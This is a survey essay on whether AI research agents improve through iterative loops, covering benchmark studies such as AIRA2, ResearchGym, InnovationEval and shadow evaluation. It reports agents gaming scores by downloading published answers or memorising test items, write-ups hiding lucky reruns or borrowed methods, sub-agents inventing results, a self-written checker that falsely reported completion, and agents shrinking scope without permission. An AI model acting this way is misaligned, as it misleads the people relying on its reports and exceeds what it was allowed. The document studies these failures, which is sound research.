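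An agent can also fit its method to quirks of the validation data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had data from six models, and its validation score was the error in predicting each model's score using the other five. Over 34 versions of the method, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The gains didn't carry over, which isn't surprising with only six models to fit, though one test model isn't much evidence.

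### AIRA-dojo: better operators helped more than better search

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) introduced AIRA, the Monte Carlo tree search agent from earlier sections, in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They built AIRA-dojo, a framework for changing an agent's search policy and operators separately. They tested agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark that awards medals according to where an agent would have placed among the human competitors. Each run lasted 24 hours on one graphics processor, and most used the model DeepSeek R1.

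They first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the search policy. The medal rate was nearly the same for greedy search, evolutionary search, and Monte Carlo tree search at three levels of exploration. Removing AIDE's memory of earlier attempts also made almost no difference.

Then they kept the greedy policy and changed the operators. The new operators prompted the model to write simple programs first and more complex ones later, encouraged longer reasoning, and included only the relevant history, such as earlier repair attempts when the model was debugging. The medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search as well raised it only to about 47%.

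The computing environment mattered even more. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in AIRA-dojo, it won medals in 45.9% of attempts, versus a published 35.2% for the same agent and model. Someone comparing two complete systems could easily mistake a difference like this for the effect of a better search.

They also measured what the agents lost by relying on validation scores. When they let an agent search as usual but picked its final version by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. A real agent can't do this, but the result shows that the search tree often already contained a better version than the one the agent chose.

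Using test scores throughout the search raised the rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, and 15 to 16.6 for the two greedy agents. Using them only to pick the final version produced the whole gain for the first two methods and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents, so most of the loss came from picking the wrong version at the end. These figures somewhat overstate what a better selection rule could achieve, because the version with the highest test score also owes part of its score to luck.

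In a longer, 90-hour experiment, AIDE levelled off. The tree search agent began to decline after about 50 hours, and the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53% before declining too. But their validation scores kept climbing. Toledo and colleagues saw this overfitting as a fundamental limit on long runs.

### AIRA2: a protected score and eight workers

The successor system, AIRA2, was an attempt by Hambardzumyan and colleagues to remove that limit. They made three main changes:

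- **Evaluation:** The system splits the labelled data once. Agents train on 80%, the system scores candidates on another 10% during the search, and it uses the last 10% only to choose the final version. Agents never see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program does the scoring.
- **Operators:** Coding agents, which can test and debug a change before submitting it, replace AIRA's single model calls.
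- **Parallel work:** Eight of these agents work at once, each with its own graphics processor, and build on a shared population of programs.

AIRA2 ran three times on each of 30 Kaggle competitions. The main measure was percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent beat. With Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 averaged 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. The strongest rival, CobraAgent, reached 72.7% in 24 hours.

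Much of AIRA2's lead comes from computing power, since it used eight processors and CobraAgent used one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used as many processor-hours as CobraAgent used in 24 hours, it stood at 71.7%. At 24 hours, CobraAgent had won medals in 78.9% of attempts and AIRA2 in 72.2%, although AIRA2 won gold far more often.

The ablations used an older model, Gemini 3.0, so their scores are lower. The table shows the percentile rank of each version:

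| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four processors | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Fixed operators instead of coding agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| No hidden, consistent evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the difference between four and eight processors means little.

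The row for independent attempts is a best-of-N control with the same processors and time. Evolution was ahead by 5.2 points after three hours, 7.8 after 24 and 10.8 after 72, while the independent attempts hardly improved after the first day. This is fairly good evidence that learning from earlier results helps more in longer runs. The independent agents could still experiment and debug before submitting, so the comparison isolates the benefit of building on earlier submissions.

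Interactive operators mostly saved time. They added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72, probably because the evolutionary loop could eventually fix the same problems over several trials.

The parallel workers improved the results as well as saving time. Eight processors running for three hours beat one processor running for 24 by 3.1 points, and the lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 processor-hours. This is a little surprising, because parallel agents have fewer results to learn from when they start. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the more varied population kept the search from getting stuck.

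AIRA2 also suggests that noisy scores may explain why advanced search policies hadn't helped in AIRA-dojo. That may be true, but the ablations don't test it, because they compare evolution with independent attempts and not with greedy search. AIRA2's policy is also quite greedy. At its temperature of 0.2, the rank rule would choose the best of four candidates 79% of the time.

To predict the benefit of more time, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the Gemini 3.0 results. With t hours and N workers, the predicted percentile rank is

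P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1).

For eight workers, the formula gives about 78% at 72 hours and 80% at 144, so doubling a three-day run would add only about two points. The formula can't predict a decline, because it always rises with time. It also describes an average, and scores on some tasks barely changed. In a competition on detecting toxic comments, the system was at about the 8th percentile after both three hours and three days.

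### Was the earlier overfitting mostly noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the decline in earlier systems came from inconsistent evaluation rather than overfitting to the validation data. When agents score their own work, each version may be scored on a different random split of the data, so a weak version with an easy split can outscore a better one. If every version is scored on the same data, an easy split raises all their scores by a similar amount.

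The last row of the table is their main evidence. Without the protected evaluation, the system scored 15.0 points lower than the full system at 24 hours and 19.7 points lower at 72 hours (the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4). At 72 hours, no other ablation lowered the score as much. However, the ablated system's own score only fell from 56.8 to 56.3 between 24 and 72 hours, so the table shows more clearly that it stopped improving than that it got worse.

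A more direct test was to choose the final version using the same data that had guided the search. If the agents had been overfitting to that data, the versions chosen this way should have scored worse on the test set over time. Their scores kept improving, and choosing with the untouched 10% instead made little difference. This is good evidence that AIRA2 itself didn't overfit much in three days.

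The ablation doesn't show that noise caused the earlier decline, because it removes the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate final selection all at once. Some of the loss could have come from agents fitting labels they could see, or from faulty scoring code. To separate these causes, researchers could give agents a fixed split with visible labels, or hidden labels with changing splits. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that true overfitting may become a problem with more computing power.

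In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the effect of access to validation data more closely by running Claude-based agents on eight datasets. The agents could submit models for scoring but couldn't see the validation examples. In one experiment, an agent that learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

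Such limited feedback also makes it possible to calculate how badly the agent could overfit. If there are N possible histories of yes-or-no answers and n validation examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

Suppose an agent submits 50 models and seven of them set a new record. The first always does, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 validation examples, the limit is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first model alone. (Both figures allow a total error probability of 5%, shared among the seven records.)

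In another experiment, a fresh agent got the training data and a summary of the winning strategy, at most 32 tokens long, but no validation feedback. It largely reproduced the original performance. A strategy that relied on quirks of particular validation examples would be hard to describe so briefly.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on held-out data, so agents can overfit when given this access and instruction. Hiding the data seems to prevent this, as it did in AIRA2, but I doubt that noise was the only problem in earlier systems whose agents could see their validation labels.

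### When agents game the score

A search can reward a false score even if nobody intended to cheat. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its scoring code compared text labels with numbers, so it reported an error of zero whatever the model predicted. No real improvement could beat that score, so the search would have kept the mediocre program as its best.

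Other cases involve obvious shortcuts. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two frontier agents in the same loop on the same task, which involved recordings of Quran recitation. One agent avoided changes that were too specific to the data, even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. Adding a paragraph that told the agents there was a held-out test ended the memorisation and most of the difference between their scores. Even so, the best program from a one-hour run did about ten times better on held-out data than the existing hand-built system, and replaced it.

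Hiding the test labels from an agent doesn't help if the answers are public. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, it beat the best recorded result on 11. They then read the code and found that only six of the 11 results were clean. In a task about financial questions, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the published answers and looking them up. In another, it had trained on data that included the test set. The other three flagged results relied on existing models that had been trained on very similar tasks or, probably, on the benchmark itself.

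These cases suggest several rules for the evaluation:

- The system should keep the scoring code and labels where the agent can't reach them, and block access to published answers.
- It should score every candidate on the same data.
- It should choose the final version on data that played no part in the search.
- A person or an independent program should inspect the winning code.

If the agent makes further changes after failing the final test, the test becomes another validation score. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for ways to make agents use fewer tokens, freezes the candidate and the acceptance rule before the final test. It rejects candidates that fail and never feeds their results back into the search.

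*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* points out that a change can raise the average score while making results worse for an important group of cases, even if the average is correct. The agent that made the change is poorly placed to notice because it has been trying to raise that average. Checking each group separately would be more likely to catch the problem.

Gains that hold up on a fresh test set don't show that the agent discovered anything. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and the agent's language model may have been trained on them. More trials could simply give the agent more chances to reproduce one.

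### What agents do with extra time

Agents can use extra time well when they have something to measure. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. When one agent got 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It needed the time mainly to run the other model on its drafts and adjust them, because it couldn't judge their difficulty by reasoning alone.

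AIRA2 used extra time in a similar way in a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. It added a second prediction task to its model, and the score got worse. The next agent saw in the logs that training had used only 15 minutes of the available nine hours and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer, which earned a bronze medal, and later changes raised this to gold. A greedy agent that had undone the first change might have missed these improvements.

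Agents also seem to adjust to their time limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran the same agent with several time limits and nearly identical prompts. Longer limits led to better final results, but the runs already differed before the shortest limit had passed. The agent probably explored more when it expected to have more time. So a researcher can't judge a 12-hour run by the first 12 hours of a longer one.

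In the largest recent test, *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ran four systems on budgets of up to a billion tokens. In the paper's own system, agents keep no conversation history between sessions. Ordinary software stores the programs and results and writes a short briefing for each session. One agent assigns experiments, and several others run them.

On all four long software-engineering tasks, this system was behind the best rival after 175 million tokens and ahead after 700 million, though each system had only one run per task. On a task about making a low-level program faster, all three of its runs beat all of its three rivals' nine runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested giving workers access to the wider research history, from which they are normally isolated. This made the program 224 processor cycles slower in a full run but only 5 to 11 cycles slower in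 tests of 100 million tokens, so the short tests greatly understated the benefit of isolation.

One of the rival systems stopped improving after 231 million tokens, though it went on to use over 700 million more. Its agents kept declaring that their programs were optimal, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions used no tools. Restarting the agents didn't help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

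Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Liu et al. of coding-agent sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster than independent sampling at first, but fell behind it as the sessions grew longer. This is one reason to split a budget into several shorter sessions. Cai and colleagues' finding that clearing the chat history helped also supports this.

Other agents stop too soon. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 66 and 70 minutes per research task, which suggests they often finished before their time was up. According to a note on the leaderboard of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, a person had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

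*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two much longer runs, both of which used less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one of the runs, the agent tried and ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left.

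## Do loops find new methods or mostly tune known ones?

Loops mostly tune and recombine known methods. This can be very useful. On some problems in AI alignment, agents' best methods beat experts' untested ideas. But when researchers asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one, they fell far short.

### Telling tuning, recombining and inventing apart

In the running example, an agent that raises the peak learning rate is tuning. If it borrows a technique from a published paper, such as averaging the model's weights during training, it is recombining. It would be inventing if it came up with a mechanism nobody had used before. The line between recombining and inventing is blurry because most new methods contain old parts.

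*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, lists some of the changes that worked in autoresearch, including new constants for a standard optimizer, an extra multiplier in the attention layers, and a different random seed, which is closer to luck than to tuning. The essay contrasts these changes with Muon, a new optimizer that people invented.

The score can't be used to separate new methods from known techniques or tuning, since any of them can lower the loss. A simple test for whether a change goes beyond tuning is whether it needs new code, though new code often implements a known technique. By that test, 59% to 96% of the ideas in Si, Yang and colleagues' searches went beyond tuning, depending on the model and the task.

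A judge can also compare each method with the literature. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had language models with web search give each method two ratings from 1 to 100, one for how far it was from published work and one for how surprising it would be to a researcher who knew that work. They told the judges to ignore whether the method worked. Even with web search, a judge could miss an obscure paper and rate a method too high.

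Finally, researchers can withhold a known method from an agent and see whether the agent finds something as good. This gives an objective score, but a high score may come from tuning and a low one from a good idea implemented badly, so someone still has to read the code.

### An attempt to match a newly published method

In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong baseline to beat and no internet access. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

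Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading puts Sol at 35%, but its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied its improvement from earlier methods rather than inventing it. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The agents' own write-ups, by contrast, gave the impression that each model had invented a new method. Both models reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the work those mechanisms were based on.

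Newer models did better, but they probably had prior knowledge of the original method, SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its description of the method never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the SDPO paper. So the agents' difficulty wasn't only a lack of originality, because they fell short even when they had the right idea.

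This is a demanding comparison. SDPO became the benchmark because it had worked, and many human research projects produce nothing as good. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed. The comparison also covers only one task and doesn't compare iteration with independent attempts.

Machine learning may not be representative either. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to that account, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. The same page warns that a generic prompt can hide human expertise in choosing problems, training the model and checking solutions. It also notes that companies may keep discoveries about AI algorithms confidential, in which case public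 studies would understate what agents have invented.

### ResearchGym: one success in 15 runs

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 and hid each one's main method, but kept the data, baselines and scoring code. It divided the work into 39 sub-tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 had three runs on each paper, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees.

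The GPT-5 agent beat the strongest supplied baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so today's agents would probably do better. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable in the same study.

The task in the successful run was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The run also beat the hidden method on one version of the main measure, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the other version it scored 0.525, below both the hidden method's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of a gain of about 31% on the first version and a loss of about 8% on the second.

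Garikaparthi and colleagues call the agent's method novel. The method explained the margin between the model's leading answers instead of the top answer's score, then added noise-based averaging and smoothing over time. The averaging technique was already well known, so the method looks more like a clever recombination than a wholly new mechanism. The agent also worked more carefully than in other runs, tracking its results and making targeted changes.

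The other runs failed in several ways:

- Agents adopted weak ideas without checking that they could reproduce the baseline. One predicted that its results would "improve substantially" while its score stayed near zero.
- They kept adjusting settings when the approach itself was wrong, or changed so much at once that they couldn't tell what had helped.
- They stuck with the first approach that ran.
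- They lost track of parallel experiments and sometimes waited for jobs that had crashed. In one case, an agent checked an unchanged log file for eight hours and decided that the computer must be delaying the output.
- Long histories filled up with irrelevant output, and summaries dropped details the agents needed.

More time didn't solve these problems. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and the best run on each task didn't improve when given another 12 hours and $10.

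Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether the agent mainly lacked ideas by giving it a short description of each hidden method. None of the hinted runs beat the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint to train a generator of artificial experience, but its generator never produced any. The hint seemed to help on a materials-science task, where the agent reached 83% of the published result, compared with 49% in its best run without the hint. Each task had only one hinted run, but the results suggest that execution was a serious bottleneck, though ideas may also have mattered.

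### Ten weeks of research on one architecture

Twelve hours may be too short to beat a published method. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes an agent's ten weeks of work on an image classifier. Image transformers normally use attention to relate different positions in an image, but this classifier could use it only between channels, the features the network computes.

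The agent tested one hypothesis at a time. It read its research log, proposed a change, recorded its reasons, submitted the experiment and paused until the result arrived. This was a greedy hill-climbing search that kept a lineage of its experiments. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes.

| Part of the run | Dataset | Hypotheses | Success rate |
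|---|---|---|---|
| Early discoveries | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 67% |
| Training settings and layout | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 71% |
| Plateau | CIFAR-10 | 29 | 21% |
| Access to papers and more freedom to edit code | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 38% |
| Larger model | CIFAR-100 | 32 | 32% |
| Harder benchmark | ImageNet | 18 | 12% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first hypothesis added 21.4 of the 26.9 points by giving each attention block a feedforward layer, a standard part of a transformer. Changes to the training settings added another 2.6 points. The study's conclusion is that the agent selected and adapted published ideas and didn't invent new ones.

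During the plateau, the agent kept suggesting plausible adjustments, but the few that helped added an average of only 0.17 points. People then gave it access to papers, let it change more of the code, and told it to base its hypotheses on the literature. The share of hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. Successful changes added 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.29 before, excluding the first hypothesis. The new ideas were more varied but not individually more valuable, perhaps because accuracy was already high. People made these changes together, so the gain can't be credited to the papers alone.

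The agent never returned to an older, rejected branch. After a bold idea failed, it made cautious proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Near the end, after one successful change on ImageNet, it tried five variations on that change and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a "fundamentally different" approach, but its next proposal was usually another variation.

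Some of this caution came from the greedy rule for accepting changes, but that rule is less able to explain the agent's retreat after bold changes failed. The study tested only one agent and one workflow, so it can't separate their effects with much confidence.

The agent did sometimes follow its own experiments over common practice. Transformers usually divide attention among several heads, but the agent tested this twice, found it worse both times, and kept a single head. The finding wasn't new, since earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion for this kind of attention.

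### Agents against 28 alignment researchers

The strongest evidence for loops comes from Chen and colleagues. They studied ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each trial, an agent proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small language model on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results and code through a forum and a leaderboard.

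Each failure had three to five benchmarks, with scores up to 1. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, its score is 20%, while an ordinary average would be 28%. If the result on any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

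Using several benchmarks was important. When agents tried to improve results on only one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

In the main experiment, the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing mostly reduced the failures in simulated conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains therefore did not come just from fitting the scores that guided the search.

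For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The comparison shows that large-scale testing can beat expert judgement without testing, but not that agents have better ideas or would beat researchers who could also run 150 trials.

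The study gives some evidence of how much iteration contributed. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents improved on the human ideas with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the starting idea mattered less than what happened afterwards. In a test on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when agents could not read one another's results. However, each condition was run only once, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. Each agent could also still learn from its own trials. The study lacked a control consisting of 150 independent proposals from the same model.

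The winning methods mostly recombined existing ideas. For deception, the best human and agent ideas both involved training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

Combining known techniques well can still help much more than tuning. In the sycophancy test, agents restricted to ordinary supervised training closed at most 6.0% of the gap, even when they could construct any training data. Allowing self-distillation, in which the model learns to match a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restriction on methods, the best result was 26.4%, from a method that combined two known techniques, self-distillation and adjusting the frozen copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic.

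### Does iteration itself narrow the ideas?

Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting methods for resisting jailbreaks into eight families and calculating the entropy of the 11 methods around each point in a run:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of methods in family i. Equal use of all eight families gives 3 bits, and using only one gives zero.

Some teams started with five different human ideas, one per agent, and others with a single shared idea. The diversity of methods began at 1.9 bits in the first group and 1.5 in the second, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, both groups, and teams with no human idea, were at about 0.4 bits, which is roughly the value when ten of 11 methods belong to the same family. The teams that started with more variety didn't score higher.

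This was an extreme case. Across all ten failures, variety fell only slightly while scores kept improving, and variety didn't correlate with success. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents also switched from supervised training to learning from preferred and rejected answers once that worked better.

The loops studied by He and colleagues also narrowed, so some loss of variety over a run seems common. But reading past results may not be the cause. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, agents without lineage proposed slightly fewer distinct groups of ideas than the full system. Ning and colleagues grouped the ideas by wording, though, which can stay varied while the underlying changes become more alike.

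Agents' ideas can also be narrow before they get any feedback. In ResearchGym, more than 20 separate runs on continual learning, where a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, all used the same basic method. The agents added a small set of trainable weights and penalised changes to important ones, giving the method names such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that the supplied baseline code often steered agents towards one approach. Best-of-N sampling would have had the same problem.

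To push for variety more directly, Chen and colleagues did two further runs in which agents could train a method only if a language model rated it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. The models that judged novelty were from the same family as the filter, so they may have shared its blind spots.

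With the filter, the score that guided the search was higher for sycophancy and about the same for power seeking. In simulated conversations, however, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, barely improving on the untrained model.

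## Do loops help when no score defines success?

Nobody has directly tested whether loops help when no score defines success. Several studies show that current loops often fail on open-ended research questions, even with days of time and repeated AI reviews, but none of these studies included a single-pass pipeline on the same questions. Feedback from AI reviewers seems to improve a paper's experiments and writing, but it rarely fixes a weak idea.

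### What an agent has to judge for itself

In the running example, the agent uses the loss to decide whether to keep a change. Suppose the question is why deeper, narrower networks train better. The agent can still run experiments, but no single number measures whether it has found the explanation. It has to judge whether its evidence is strong enough, when it has answered the question, and whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or only that the test was too small. If it mistakenly rejects an idea because of one weak test, it may abandon a whole line of work.

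Developers usually replace the missing score with an AI reviewer, which reads the draft and lists its faults. Whether the loop helps then depends on whether the reviewer notices the right faults and on what the agent does about them. Agents also struggled in ResearchGym and in Epoch AI's test, both of which had scores, so the lack of a score may not explain every failure below.

### Two unpublished questions and six days

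In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

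Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, additional computing time and full internet access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. On a six-point scale, the original authors gave the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the detector paper a 1 (strong reject).

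The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but problems arose after the first results.

On the personality question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. On the detector question, the agent started with its most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and rejected them when they failed these weak tests. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

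The detector agent then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives no advantage in detecting such failures. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent's own reviewer had made almost the same objection, so the agent had access to the information it needed.

That reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round (Kirgis and colleagues mention dozens of rounds in their summary and fifteen in their results). The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to redesign the study. They gave similar weight to the serious and minor objections in the reviews. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

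The loops did correct some mistakes. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in a first review, the personality agent ran stronger experiments, and a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. The detector agent found a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its conclusion. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive. So the loops could remove false claims, but they were bad at finding something better to replace them.

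The AI reviewers may not have been good judges, either. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The setup also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have contributed to the detector agent's overconfident negative result.

### A second model and the problem of unblinded grading

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, to check whether the first model or its scaffold was to blame. This agent found a dataset with real changes over time or between groups, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. The first two agents had underspent, but this one spent its $3,000 budget too quickly, using it all in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money was gone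 by the time it began testing its chosen solution at a larger scale.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers they graded, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. One added that the personality paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint about its approach as much as its quality. Some of the study's organisers were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs.

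I doubt bias explains the low scores, because many of the objections are easy to check. The personality agent picked its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait. The detector agent compared its method with its own reimplementation of a rival method, although the rival method's code was public. Blind grading would still be better, and two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

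### 135 follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, covering 15 follow-up projects proposed by scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents each attempted every project. For each project, they received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Some projects had a number to improve, but about half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma behaviour stops working.

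The agents had no time limit. When one stopped, the system relaunched it and prompted it to assess its own work, for up to five rounds. The loop ended early if the agent decided its paper was complete.

An automated judge then checked whether each paper was honest, whether it included everything required, and whether it met the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. (A paper could have several of these faults.)

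The newest models did better on the honesty check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

The overall result of zero is partly due to strict grading, because a single failed item failed the whole condition. Some items required records, such as a timestamped plan, whose absence doesn't make a finding false. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 13 papers, the completeness check on eight and the scientist's standard on four. GPT-6 Astra also judged all the work, so the model with the best results was grading itself.

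Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts to see why the agents had stopped too soon. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but didn't go back to fix it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the project without permission.

One agent, using Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete while four planned experiments were missing. More rounds of review didn't help, because the agent kept trusting the same faulty check. A checker that took its list from the original plan would have caught the omission.

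Each agent also scored about the same on projects where it spent more time or took more steps as on its other projects. Harder projects may have taken longer, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless.

### When agents score their own revisions

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe ResearchArena, which let three agents choose their own questions in 13 areas of computer science. The agents (Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Kimi Code running K2.5 and Codex running GPT-5.4) together produced 117 papers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none was good enough for a top conference.

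The agents reviewed their own work after forming the idea, after running the experiments and after writing the paper. If the review score was below a threshold, they revised it, up to three times per stage. The table shows the average change in score after a revision, with the share of revisions that raised the score in brackets.

| Agent | Idea | Experiments | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 (100%) | +2.2 (88%) | 0.0 (43%) |
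| Codex | +0.4 (35%) | +2.0 (78%) | +1.5 (64%) |
| Kimi Code | +3.0 (100%) | +2.2 (91%) | +1.6 (61%) |

Zhang and colleagues say refinement helped with ideas and experiments but did little for the writing. The table supports this only for Claude Code, because the other two agents' papers gained about 1.5 points per revision.

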